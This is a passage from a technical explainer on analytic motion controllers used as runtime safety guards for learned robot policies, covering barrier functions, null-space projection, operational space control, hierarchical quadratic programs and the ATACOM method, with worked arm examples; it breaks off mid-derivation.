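# Analytic motion controllers as runtime guards for learned robot policies

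## What a motion guard does and where it sits

A motion guard is a controller between a robot's decision-making software and its motors. It can change or refuse a motion command while the robot runs. Engineers build it from an explicit model of the robot and a list of limits, such as a table top that the hand must not strike or an angle that a joint must not pass. Such guards matter more now that neural networks produce the commands of many robots. A *learned policy* is a neural network that maps sensor readings, and often an instruction, to robot commands. Large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions are called *vision-language-action models*. A policy learns its behaviour from recorded examples, so its output is hard to predict in an *out-of-distribution situation*, one unlike those examples.

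Control engineers call this general arrangement run time assurance or safety filtering, and it predates learned robots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A robot guard works the same way, with a neural network in place of the pilot.

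### One control cycle

When a robot arm picks fruit off a table, cameras supply images and joint sensors supply angles. The policy turns these, together with the instruction, into an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands. *$\pi_0$* (2024), which introduced the vision-language-action model π0, reports that this step takes the model 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card with three cameras. The robot then carries out the chunk without using new images. Chunks typically last between half a second and two seconds, according to a survey by Zhang and Deng (2026) in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. A hand moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in half a second.

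Zhang and Deng report that nearly all policies of this kind output positions, either joint angles or a pose of the hand. Some, including the policy in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), output the pose as a small change from the current one. Dividing that change by the length of the time step gives a velocity, so a guard that works on velocities can sit behind a policy that outputs either positions or velocities.

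A fast low-level controller sits at the other end of the chain. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes a research arm's interface, which accepts joint or hand velocities a thousand times a second and returns joint measurements at the same rate. A controller inside the robot turns those velocities into motor torques but offers little protection. Zhang and Deng explain that the low-level controller on a position-controlled arm cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle, so if something blocks the hand, the torque grows with the position error until something yields or a limit trips.

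The guard sits between the policy and this low-level controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a mapping from the robot's current state $x$ and a desired command $u_{\text{des}}$ to the command $u_{\text{act}}$ that the robot receives. Its first priority is to satisfy the constraints, and its second is to keep $u_{\text{act}}$ close to $u_{\text{des}}$. The guard usually runs faster than the policy. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 15 policy commands and 60 guard updates per second. At these rates, a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second travels about 13 millimetres between policy commands and about 3 millimetres between guard updates. The guard also keeps using new joint measurements in the middle of a chunk, when the policy's information is already old.

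### Joints, hand and Jacobian

A two-link arm that moves in a vertical plane illustrates the geometry. Each link is half a metre long. The shoulder angle $q_1$ and the elbow angle $q_2$ determine the arm's posture, and the space of all such pairs is its *configuration space*. Limits and goals are usually easier to state in other coordinates, such as the hand's horizontal position $x_h$ and height $z_h$, which define a *task space*.

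The *Jacobian* is the matrix that converts joint velocities into task-space velocities. Its entries depend on the posture. Let the upper link point straight out and the forearm hang straight down, with the hand just touching a table half a metre below the shoulder. In that posture the Jacobian gives

$$\dot{x}_h = 0.5\,\dot{q}_1 + 0.5\,\dot{q}_2, \qquad \dot{z}_h = 0.5\,\dot{q}_1,$$

where a dot means rate of change. Turning the shoulder moves the hand both sideways and vertically. Turning the elbow moves it only sideways, at least for an instant, since the numbers change as soon as the arm does. This is one reason why a guard recomputes its correction many times a second.

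This arm has one more joint than it needs to set the height of the hand, so engineers call it *redundant* for that task. The spare motion, here the elbow's, doesn't change the height. Real arms are often redundant by design. Specifying a hand's position and orientation in space takes six numbers, and the arm in Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* has seven joints, so its elbow can swing while the hand stays still. The same document lists limits for each joint, which are the simplest constraints a guard can enforce. The first joint, for example, can turn about 2.35 radians either way, at up to 2 radians per second.

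### Staying safe and coming to rest

Engineers write a safety constraint as a function $h(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive when the constraint is satisfied. For the toy arm, $h$ can be the height of the hand above the table. The *safe set* is the set of states that satisfy every stated constraint. It is *forward invariant* if a robot that starts inside it stays inside it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe if its safe set is forward invariant.

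They trace the basic test back to a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s. Provided that $h$ is smooth and its slope does not vanish at the edge of the set, the set is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any state on that edge. For the toy arm this says that a hand at table height must not move down, so $\dot{z}_h \geq 0$. (Control barrier functions extend the test to the interior of the set, where it becomes a limit on the speed of approach.)

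A robot also has to be physically able to pass the test. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it satisfies the constraint, but no braking will help. They keep the name "safe set" for the smaller set of states from which the controller can go on satisfying the constraints, and call the larger one the constraint set. A designer can close much of the gap by writing the stopping distance into the constraint itself. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review whose author heads a company in the field, uses

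$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

for speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and braking deceleration $a$. A mobile robot at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of a quarter of a second, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the guard has to intervene, although nothing is yet in contact.

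Control theory has historically paid more attention to *stability*. A controller that is asymptotically stable at a goal brings the robot to the goal and holds it there, but stability does not guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles on the way. An arm with a stable controller can knock a glass off the table and still settle at its target. If the target is below the table top, the arm can come to rest with its hand pressing against the table.

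The two properties overlap. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an asymptotically stable set is also forward invariant, so a robot already at its stable goal will stay there. This does not guarantee that the robot is safe on the way to the goal. A stability proof can establish that too, if there is a region around the goal that lies wholly inside the safe set and that the controller never lets the robot leave. Ames and colleagues consider this overly restrictive, because the same proof also implies a family of smaller regions nested inside that one, none of which the robot can leave once it enters, so it could never back away from its goal, even through empty space.

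### Why the guard does not depend on training data

Most large robot policies learn by behaviour cloning, in which training adjusts the network until its commands match those of a human demonstrator. Tölle and colleagues argue that such a policy can be unsafe even if every demonstration was safe. More data brings the policy closer to the demonstrators' behaviour, but matching them in the recorded situations does not limit what the policy might command in others. In their tests, π0 still drove the arm into the table after fine-tuning on 300 expert demonstrations.

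A policy can end up outside its training data even when every object is familiar. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025) describes how an early mistake can cascade until the robot's observations are far from the training distribution and it can't recover. Purely safe demonstrations may make this worse, since a demonstrator who never comes close to hitting the table never records how to get out of that position. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, point out that real datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so the cases that matter most have the fewest examples. Some of these cases, such as a person or an animal stepping into the reach of a heavy arm, would be too dangerous to record. The policy's confidence can't make up for the missing examples because, as Or puts it formally, a high probability for an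 action under the model does not imply that the action is permissible.

The table guard of the toy arm, by contrast, uses only two joint angles, two link lengths, the height of the table and the commanded velocities. It does not use the training recordings, so the condition $\dot{z}_h \geq 0$ at table height is just as correct when there is an unfamiliar fruit on the table, the lighting changes or the policy receives a nonsensical instruction. Hobbs and colleagues state more generally that a guard with a valid proof keeps the system safe whatever the primary controller is. Engineers also need not repeat the proof when they change that controller, which is very convenient if it is a network that they retrain often.

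All of this depends on the guard's own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees from a model are invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from it. Tölle and colleagues assume that the robot's state is available, that the command enters the model linearly, and that the constraints are known, differentiable formulas. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the state estimate must be up to date and have justified error bounds, that a feasible correction must exist, and that the robot needs a fallback when the computation fails. If the guard's model places a table two centimetres too low, the guard will allow the hand to hit the real table, whether the scene is familiar or new.

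The policy and the guard fail for different reasons, and the guard's value depends on how much those reasons differ. They differ most for joint limits, self-collision and fixed surfaces, where the guard needs only joint angles and known dimensions, which an unusual scene doesn't affect. They differ less when the guard gets an obstacle's position from a neural network that processes camera images, because a scene that misleads the policy may mislead the detector too. The argument no longer applies in the same form if the guard itself is learned. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies a learned filter, in which a trained network estimates whether a command satisfies a constraint given in words. One of the paper's research questions is how far such a filter generalizes beyond the constraints in its training.

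The guarantee also covers only the constraints that someone has written down. Kim and colleagues observe that a physical filter cannot detect when context makes handing over a knife dangerous. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that an intervention can push the policy away from the behaviour in its demonstrations. Task performance may then suffer even though the guard's formula still holds.

### Three ways to attach a guard

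In the simplest arrangement, the guard replaces the policy's finished command with the nearest permitted one. *Your Model Already Knows* does this by enclosing the hand and each object in an ellipsoid and changing the command as little as possible while keeping the ellipsoids apart. It triggers an emergency stop if no command would keep them apart. Because such a filter acts only on the commanded motion, it is compatible with different policies and needs no retraining, as *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) notes. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) also leaves the policy frozen and uses the geometry of the workcell to determine when the filter intervenes.

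The designer of a guard must choose how to measure "nearest". Suppose the policy of the toy arm commands $\dot{q}_1 = -0.4$ and $\dot{q}_2 = 0.6$ radians per second while the hand is at table height. The hand would move sideways at 0.1 metres per second and down into the table at 0.2. A guard that measures closeness in hand velocity removes the downward motion and keeps the sideways motion at 0.1. A guard that measures closeness in joint velocity stops the shoulder and leaves the elbow's velocity unchanged, so the hand moves sideways at 0.3 metres per second, three times as fast as the policy intended. Both corrections satisfy the table constraint, but the second is more likely to knock over a nearby glass.

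The controller can instead give the policy an action space that it has already shaped. With the toy hand on the table, the policy would supply only the sideways speed $s$, and the controller would convert it into $\dot{q}_1 = 0$ and $\dot{q}_2 = 2s$. No value of $s$ then produces a downward motion. Unlike a filter, which passes harmless commands through unchanged, a shaped action space translates every command. The two designs can overlap, though. Tölle and colleagues put such a layer behind an already trained π0 and choose the translation so that each action keeps as much of its original meaning as possible, so they don't have to fine-tune π0 for the layer.

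The remaining option is to blend. The policy contributes one motion, safety behaviours contribute others, and the controller combines them. This is the oldest of the three ideas, and it goes back to the artificial potential fields of Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, which grew out of work on an arm in Montpellier in 1978. The goal attracts the hand and obstacles repel it. At a distance $\rho$ from an obstacle, the repulsive potential is

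$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho_0}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } \rho \leq \rho_0,$$

and zero beyond $\rho_0$, with $\eta$ a constant that sets its strength. The force on the hand is the downhill slope of this potential, and the Jacobian converts it into joint forces. Because forces add, the controller can sum over several obstacles and over several points along the arm.

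Khatib's reason for putting collision avoidance in the controller still applies. Planning software had handled it before, but ran orders of magnitude slower than the robot could respond. He moved it into the fast control loop, which ran at 225 cycles a second on the computers of the time. His system controlled a PUMA 560 arm and avoided moving obstacles that it located by vision. A learned policy that updates a few times a second is also much slower than the robot can respond.

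Blending has two weaknesses. First, in an ordinary weighted sum, safety is a *soft constraint*, meaning that a strong enough push from the task overrides it. Khatib's potential grows without limit near a surface, so in theory the repulsion always exceeds the attraction, but real motors have a maximum force and a hand can arrive too fast for them to stop it. Second, as Khatib himself described, attraction and repulsion can cancel in a cluttered space, and the arm then settles in a stable position short of its goal. Local methods can free it from some of these positions. For complex tasks, he left the problem to a slower planner that would supply intermediate goals, while the fast controller handled the obstacles on the way to each.

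## Null-space projection: ranking safety above the learned command

In a blend, a strong enough task command can outweigh safety. Null-space projection prevents this by giving safety priority. The controller satisfies a safety task first, and the learned policy may use only the joint motions that leave the protected quantity unchanged. Those motions form the *null space* of the safety task. On the two-link arm of the previous section, turning the elbow was a null-space motion for the height of the hand.

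### The projector

Let $x$ be the protected quantity and $J$ its Jacobian, so that $\dot{x} = J\dot{q}$. Safety requires some velocity $\dot{x}_{\text{safe}}$, which is zero if the guard only has to hold $x$ where it is. A robot with more joints than protected quantities can meet this requirement in many ways. The way with the smallest joint velocities, measured by their sum of squares, is $J^+\dot{x}_{\text{safe}}$, where

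$$J^+ = J^T(JJ^T)^{-1}$$

is the *pseudo-inverse* of $J$. The formula needs the rows of $J$ to be independent, and in that case $JJ^+ = I$, the identity matrix.

The *null-space projector* is $N = I - J^+J$. Multiplying by $J$ gives $JN = J - JJ^+J = 0$, so any joint velocity that has passed through $N$ leaves $x$ unchanged. The two-level command is

$$\dot{q} = J^+\dot{x}_{\text{safe}} + N\dot{q}_{\text{policy}}.$$

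Multiplying this by $J$ as well gives $\dot{x} = \dot{x}_{\text{safe}}$, which no longer contains the policy's command. If a network outputs a hundred times its usual speed, the unprotected motion gets a hundred times faster, but the protected quantity moves exactly as before.

The same command can be rearranged as

$$\dot{q} = \dot{q}_{\text{policy}} + J^+(\dot{x}_{\text{safe}} - J\dot{q}_{\text{policy}}),$$

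which is the policy's command plus the smallest change in joint velocity that satisfies the safety task. Null-space projection is therefore the filter from the previous section that measures closeness in joint velocity.

Escande, Mansard and Wieber, in *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, trace the use of spare joints for a second objective to Liégeois in 1977 and Hanafusa and colleagues in 1981. According to *CASCLIK* (2019), which presents software for this kind of control, Hanafusa's group had a seven-joint robot track a trajectory in the null space of obstacle avoidance, so avoidance took priority over tracking, as a guard requires. Maciejewski and Klein (1985) addressed moving obstacles in *Obstacle Avoidance for Kinematically Redundant Manipulators in Dynamically Varying Environments*.

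Many controllers use the opposite order. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the motion of the hand comes first and a comfortable arm posture comes second, in the null space. The paper adds that learned policies often command only the hand and leave the rest of the arm to a controller of this type. The projector then keeps the posture task from disturbing the policy's command, but it does not prevent that command from driving the robot into the table. The mathematics is the same in either order, so an engineer told that a robot "uses null-space control" still needs to find out which task ranks first.

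### A three-link example

A planar arm has three links, each one metre long, at angles of 0°, 90° and 0° to the horizontal. The tip is therefore two metres out from the base and one metre up. Each entry in the Jacobian of tip height is the horizontal distance from a joint to the tip, so $J = [2, 1, 1]$.

The policy commands $(-0.3, 0, 0)$ radians per second. Only the first joint turns, and the tip would fall at 0.6 metres per second. The guard's task is to hold the tip level. Here $JJ^T = 6$, and the projection gives

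$$N\dot{q}_{\text{policy}} = (-0.3, 0, 0) + \tfrac{0.6}{6}(2, 1, 1) = (-0.1, 0.1, 0.1).$$

The tip's vertical velocity is now $2(-0.1) + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0$, as it should be. But the end of the first link still falls at 0.1 metres per second, because nobody listed it as a point to protect. If there is a box under the first link, the arm will hit it even though the formula holds.

The obvious fix, protecting that point's height too, stops the arm, even though it has three joints and only two protected heights. The point's height has the Jacobian $[1, 0, 0]$, so holding it constant means that the first joint can't turn. The tip then stays at the same height only if the second and third joints turn by equal and opposite amounts. This leaves one direction of motion, $(0, 1, -1)$, which swings the tip sideways. The policy's command has no component along it, so the projection removes the whole command.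 If the policy had also turned the second joint at 0.2 radians per second, the guard would have let through $(0, 0.1, -0.1)$.

To protect both points, the controller has to stack their two Jacobians into one matrix and project onto the null space they share. If it applies the two projectors one after the other, the second can undo the protection from the first. Projecting for the tip gives $(-0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ as before. Projecting that result for the link end sets the first entry to zero, which leaves $(0, 0.1, 0.1)$, and the tip now rises at 0.2 metres per second. This may be harmless over a table but is unsafe under a shelf.

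### More than two ranks

Stacking treats all protected quantities as equals, which works as long as the robot can satisfy them together. When it can't, a controller needs an order. Escande and colleagues set out the standard recursion, which they credit to Siciliano and Slotine (1991). For the task at rank $k$, with Jacobian $J_k$ and desired velocity $\dot{x}_k$,

$$\dot{q}_k = \dot{q}_{k-1} + (J_kN_{k-1})^+(\dot{x}_k - J_k\dot{q}_{k-1}),$$

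where $N_{k-1}$ projects onto the shared null space of all higher ranks. The recursion starts from $\dot{q}_0 = 0$ and $N_0 = I$. The last bracket is the velocity that task $k$ still lacks after the higher tasks have had their way. The matrix $J_kN_{k-1}$ describes what the remaining joint motions can do about it. Any correction it produces lies in the null space of everything above, so the higher tasks don't notice. If the remaining motions can't supply the full velocity, the pseudo-inverse comes as close as it can in the least-squares sense.

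A learned policy goes in the last rank, where how much of its task survives can depend on whether it outputs joint velocities or tip velocities. Suppose that the guard protects only the end of the first link. If the policy outputs the joint velocities $(-0.3, 0, 0)$, the projection removes the whole command. Without the guard, it would have moved the tip outwards at 0.3 metres per second and down at 0.6. If the policy outputs that tip velocity instead, the recursion produces it with the other joints, using $(0, -0.3, -0.3)$. The tip then moves as commanded while the first link stays still. So when the guard protects some part of the arm other than the hand, a policy that commands the hand loses less of its task.

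Engineers can also give each task a weight in place of a rank, which makes safety a soft constraint again. (Riemannian motion policies, which come later, refine this option with weights that depend on direction.)

### Torque control and the mass of the arm

So far we have assumed that the robot carries out the velocities it receives. Some controllers command motor torques instead, and the ordinary projector is not enough for them because inertia couples the links.

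Each link of the two-link arm has a mass of 2 kilograms, spread evenly along its length. The arm is at rest with its hand just above the table, and the motors cancel gravity. The elbow motor then applies 1 newton-metre to swing the forearm outwards. Turning the elbow doesn't change the height of the hand, so the ordinary projector passes this torque unchanged. But the motor also pushes back on the upper link with the same torque, so the shoulder joint accelerates downwards at 1.5 radians per second squared and the hand accelerates towards the table at 0.75 metres per second squared.

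Khatib's operational space formulation of 1987 deals with this coupling by writing the equations of motion in the coordinates of the hand. *Operational Space Control of Constrained and Underactuated Systems* (2011) summarizes it as a way to separate the dynamics of the task from those of the null space, so that one set of torques acts only at the hand and another produces only null-space motion. The equation of motion of the arm is

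$$M\ddot{q} + c + g = \Gamma,$$

where $M$ is the mass matrix, $c$ the velocity-dependent forces, $g$ gravity and $\Gamma$ the joint torques. Lecture notes from Iowa State University follow a projected torque through this equation. A secondary torque $\Gamma_0$, projected with some generalized inverse $J^{\#}$, adds

$$JM^{-1}(I - J^TJ^{\#T})\,\Gamma_0$$

to the acceleration of the hand. For most choices of inverse this is not zero. Setting it to zero for every $\Gamma_0$ and solving for the inverse gives

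$$\bar{J} = M^{-1}J^T\Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = (JM^{-1}J^T)^{-1}.$$

Khatib, Quinlan and Williams (1997), in *Robot planning and control*, call $\bar{J}$ the *dynamically consistent* inverse. The matrix $\Lambda$ is the effective mass at the hand. The torque command becomes

$$\Gamma = J^TF + (I - J^T\bar{J}^T)\,\Gamma_0,$$

where $F$ is the force that the first task needs at the hand. In the two-link example, the new projector adds 1 newton-metre at the shoulder to the 1 newton-metre at the elbow. That cancels the reaction, and the forearm starts to swing without any vertical acceleration of the hand.

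The torque version needs an accurate $M$ as well as the link lengths, because its cancellation is only as exact as the masses used to compute it. This makes it slightly less independent of novelty, since a robot that picks up an object of unknown weight changes its own mass matrix. *Operational space control* (Nakanishi, Cory and colleagues, 2008) compared several controllers of this family in theory and in extensive experiments. It found that one of the simplified variants, which works with accelerations, could outperform more elaborate ones in task performance, ease of tuning and robustness to modelling errors.

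### Running out of joints

Each quantity the guard holds fixed removes one degree of freedom from the policy. A seven-joint arm needs six to follow a full hand pose, so the guard can fix one quantity without affecting the hand. If it fixes a second, the hand can no longer move and rotate freely in every direction.

Real scenes have far more than two things to protect. Morton and Pavone demonstrate a controller with 168 safety conditions active at once. They object that earlier ranked schemes don't scale, because each constraint needs its own place in the hierarchy and its own null space. Their alternative combines the operational space formulation with control barrier functions and belongs with the barrier-function methods. A guard that held 168 quantities fixed on a seven-joint arm would almost certainly leave it unable to move. Ranking is usable only because most limits are irrelevant at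 any given moment, which is why much of the later literature is about switching them on and off.

### Singular configurations

Ranked tasks can also interfere with each other in postures where each would be easy on its own. Suppose the first-ranked task is to hold the end of the three-link arm's first link still, so the first joint can't turn. The second-ranked task is to raise the end of the middle link at 0.05 metres per second, perhaps to clear an obstacle. Only the second joint can do this, and when the middle link is one degree from vertical, that joint has a horizontal lever of 1.7 centimetres. It would have to turn at 2.9 radians per second, well above the limit of 2 for the Franka arm's first joint.

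When the middle link is exactly vertical, the lever is zero, so the matrix $J_2N_1$ loses rank and the pseudo-inverse returns a velocity of zero. The commanded velocity therefore drops from very high to zero within one degree. This posture is singular only because of the ranking. Without the first task, the first joint could do the lifting with a lever of a metre.

Escande and colleagues prove that the solution of a ranked problem changes continuously except when one of these matrices changes rank. To limit the high speeds near those changes, they suggest adding a damping term at each priority level, putting a hard bound on joint velocity or acceleration, or detecting the tasks that are close to singular and dropping them. In the operational space formulation, Khatib and colleagues instead treat an arm in a singular posture as redundant and keep controlling the hand in the remaining directions.

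Damping replaces $JJ^T$ in the pseudo-inverse with $JJ^T + \lambda^2I$, which keeps the inverse small. But if the safety projector uses the damped inverse, $JN$ is no longer exactly zero, which matters more for a guard than for an ordinary controller. In the three-link example, with $\lambda^2 = 0.3$, the tip would sink at about 3 centimetres per second when the guard should be holding it level. A designer can avoid this by damping only the lower-ranked corrections and keeping the safety projector exact. Lower-ranked tasks then slow down near a singularity, which is better than weakening the safety constraint.

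### Limits that switch on and off

Most safety limits are inequalities. For example, the tip may be anywhere above the table, and only downward motion at table height is a problem. The projector derived above enforces an equation, so it also stops the tip from rising. A guard that always applied it would keep the robot safe but hold the tip at its current height.

One old solution replaces the limit with a repulsive potential, like Khatib's, and applies the repulsion in the null space of the main task. Escande and colleagues explain why this doesn't suit a top-ranked safety task. The potential turns the inequality into an equation that applies everywhere, even far from the obstacle, so in the top rank it would use up joints when there is no danger. In a lower rank, avoidance isn't guaranteed, because it happens only if the main task leaves enough joints free.

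*Set-based tasks* keep the inequality as it is. The controller first computes the command without the limit. If the protected quantity is inside its permitted range, or at the edge and moving inwards, the command goes through unchanged. If it is at the edge and about to leave, the controller inserts a task at the top rank that freezes it. For a single lower limit the rule is

$$\dot{q} = \dot{q}_{\text{policy}} + J^+\max(0,\, -J\dot{q}_{\text{policy}})$$

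whenever the quantity is at its limit. This enforces Nagumo's condition from the previous section. Di Lillo et al. describe how Moe and colleagues built such tasks directly into the ranked recursion in 2016 and tested them on a fixed-base arm.

Each limit can be active or inactive, so ten limits allow 1,024 combinations, and the controller has to find the least restrictive one that satisfies every limit. The guarantee also applies only to limits that rank above all the equality tasks, because a task can override a limit ranked below it. And since the rule does nothing until a limit is reached, the command can change abruptly at that point. In the three-link example, the tip would be falling at 0.6 metres per second in one control cycle and would have to stop in the next, which no motor can do.

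Smooth activation softens that edge. The controller multiplies the correction by a factor $a$ that grows from 0 to 1 as the tip approaches the limit. At $a = 0.5$, the tip of the example arm still falls at 0.3 metres per second, and it comes to rest as $a$ reaches 1. Di Lillo et al. note, in discussing an earlier controller for an underwater vehicle with an arm, that the ranking isn't strict during the smoothing. This is hardly a problem for a single limit, because a gradual slowdown is desirable and the tip still stops in time if the zone is wide enough. It matters more when two tasks compete inside the zone, because the lower-priority task can then interfere with the higher-priority one. *Whole-body hierarchical motion and force control for humanoid robots* handles such transitions inside an optimization. Its controller can reorder several tasks at once, and switch tasks on or off, while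 the robot runs.

### Ranking by optimization

*Hierarchical quadratic programs* are the most general remedy. A quadratic program finds the values that minimize a sum of squares subject to linear conditions, and it accepts inequalities directly. The hierarchical form solves one such problem per rank. At rank $k$ it minimizes $\|w_k\|^2$ subject to

$$J_i\dot{q} \leq b_i + w_i^* \;\text{ for } i < k, \qquad J_k\dot{q} \leq b_k + w_k.$$

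The bound $b_k$ is the velocity that the limit allows, and the *slack* $w_k$ is the amount by which the command exceeds it. The solver finds the smallest possible slack for each rank and fixes it as $w_k^*$, which no lower rank may increase. A limit that isn't close to being reached doesn't restrict the solution or use up any degrees of freedom. The tangent-space method in the next section also uses slack variables, but to turn each inequality into an equation.

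Escande and colleagues tested their solver on HRP-2, a humanoid robot with 36 degrees of freedom, at 200 control cycles a second. In one simulation, the robot reached for a ball. Joint limits had the highest priority, followed by foot contact, balance, the right hand, keeping the ball in view and, last, a well-centred posture. When the ball was far to the left, the robot gave up the centred posture but kept its balance. When the ball was out of reach on the right, it eventually lost sight of the ball as well. The robot gave up the lowest-priority tasks first, as a safety ranking requires.

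Speed used to be an obstacle, but on random problems with 100 variables and only equations, their solver typically took less than a millisecond, about a tenth of the time the classical recursion took. With inequalities and six to eight ranks, the older method of solving a cascade of separate programs took about twice as long as theirs. Herzog, Righetti and colleagues (2013) ran such cascades on a real torque-controlled humanoid that had to keep its balance. They had to simplify the optimization to run it in the fast torque loop, but it worked despite errors in the model and estimated state.

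Three details matter when the program serves as a guard. First, it returns a command even if the top-ranked safety limits contradict each other, because the slack absorbs the violation. A guard should therefore check the slack of its safety ranks and trigger a stop when it isn't zero. Second, Escande and colleagues can't bound the number of steps their solver needs, so they cap the steps per cycle and resume the search in the next one. They argue that the unfinished answer is close enough to the best one in practice. This is good engineering, but it's weaker than a proof that every command is safe. Third, their stability proof assumes that standing still satisfies every limit, which is true when the obstacle is a table but not when a person is walking towards the arm and only moving away may be safe.

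The optimization also does not find hazards by itself. In the HRP-2 experiments, the programmers had to specify which body part should avoid which object, so this controller, too, would have missed the box under the first link of the three-link arm.

### Learning in the null space

In an early paper, *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) gave a learned policy the lowest rank. Their concern was reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries random variations of its behaviour and keeps those that earn a higher reward. This randomness is dangerous for a real arm. Their controller solves a hierarchical quadratic program that ranks obstacle avoidance and joint limits above the learned movement. They argue that the resulting motion can't violate these higher-ranked tasks, whatever exploration strategy the learner uses.

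The policy was a network with one hidden layer, tiny by current standards, that took the position of the hand and returned its velocity. In the first experiment, a simulated seven-joint arm had to reach a point near an obstacle. Each version ran for ten trials of up to 300 attempts.

| Tasks above the learned movement | Trials with a collision | Trials that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
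| obstacle avoidance | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| obstacle avoidance, hand kept on a plane | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense. Avoidance removed the collisions but did not improve learning. Learning improved when the extra plane task cut the search from three dimensions to two and the policy from 747 parameters to 98, after which the robot needed 84 attempts on average. A higher-ranked task can therefore help a learner by removing choices, as long as an engineer knows which choices are useless.

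In the second experiment, a real two-armed ABB YuMi robot learned to grasp a box and an oddly shaped toy with one arm. The higher-ranked tasks kept the gripper aligned with the object and on the surface of an imaginary cylinder around it, which left two dimensions to explore for the toy and one for the box. All ten trials with each object succeeded, after an average of 39 attempts for the toy and 16 for the box. This is good evidence that a robot can learn quickly in a null space, but weaker evidence about collisions, because the ranked tasks here governed the gripper's approach to the object and the collision counts come from the simulation.

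Lundell and colleagues acknowledge that their learned policies are local and don't expect them to work in new situations, such as when the object is turned to a different angle. They suggest larger neural networks as one way to help the policies generalize. If the box is turned, the arm still stays within its joint limits, but whether it avoids the box depends on whether someone has updated the box's position in the controller.

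Some later work puts learned components elsewhere in the ranking. In *Inferring the Geometric Nullspace of Robot Skills from Human Demonstrations* (2021), a six-joint arm grasps a cup while avoiding an obstacle, with avoidance ranked higher. The robot has learned from demonstrations which changes to the grasp make no difference, such as where it holds the cup, and the solver uses that freedom to get around the obstacle. The paper also demonstrates the reverse order, in which a learned skill with the top rank keeps a cup upright while a person pushes the robot's arm around. In that case, whether the liquid stays in the cup depends on whether the learned skill is correct.

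Lin and Howard (2016), in *Learning Null Space Projections in Operational Space Formulation*, learn the projector itself from recorded movements, with no prior knowledge of the constraint. One natural way of fitting the projector can overestimate the size of the null space, which would let a guard pass motions that the real constraint forbids. They correct this by adding a second term to the fit, which works if the recordings are varied enough, so a guard using such a projector would still depend on its training data.

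Recent work on larger policies raises a different concern about how the correction changes the movement. In the three-link example, the policy commanded one joint to turn and the guard moved all three. *X-Safe* (2026), a guard for learned arm policies, cites evidence that projecting commands onto the boundary of the safe region often makes both training and deployment unstable. It keeps its corrections consistent with the direction the policy proposed. The drawback is that the three-link arm would have to stop when its tip is at the limit. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) reports that, in a test where a policy pushes a T-shaped block past obstacles, projecting the policy's actions lowered its task score because it disrupted the delicate pattern of contact that pushing requires. That projection acted on the actions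 directly and involved no ranked tasks, but a null-space guard changes a command in much the same way when it redistributes motion among the joints.

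## Restricting actions to directions that keep the constraints

The set-based tasks of the previous section brake abruptly when the robot reaches a limit. *ATACOM*, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", slows motion toward the limit gradually, using the same formula at every distance. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) set out the theory in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*. They designed the method for robots that learn by trial and error, but it accepts commands from any policy, and Tölle and colleagues apply it to commands from π0.

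### From a limit to a surface

The designer writes each limit as a function $g(s) \leq 0$ of the robot's state $s$, which is the function $h$ of the first section with its sign reversed. If a hand must not pass a wall, for example, $g$ is minus the distance to the wall. A null-space method needs equations, so ATACOM adds a *slack variable* $\mu \geq 0$ to each limit and requires that

$$g(s) + \mu = 0.$$

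For the wall, $\mu$ is just the distance that is left.

The combinations of state and slack that satisfy all these equations form the *constraint manifold*. With one wall and one direction of travel, it is a half-line on a graph of position against slack, because moving a centimetre towards the wall reduces the slack by a centimetre. The directions that run along the manifold at a given point form its *tangent space*. As long as the robot and the slack change only in those directions, $g + \mu$ stays at zero. Because $\mu$ is never negative, $g$ is never positive.

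Something has to keep $\mu$ from going negative, though. ATACOM treats the slack as a second quantity under its control, which changes at the rate

$$\dot{\mu} = \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu.$$

Here $u_\mu$ is a virtual command, and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at $\mu = 0$ and increases with $\mu$. The slack therefore changes more slowly as it approaches zero. Liu and colleagues prove that a positive slack can't reach zero in finite time if the virtual command is bounded.

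For an arm that follows velocity commands, staying on the manifold means that

$$J_g\dot{q} + A\,u_\mu = 0,$$

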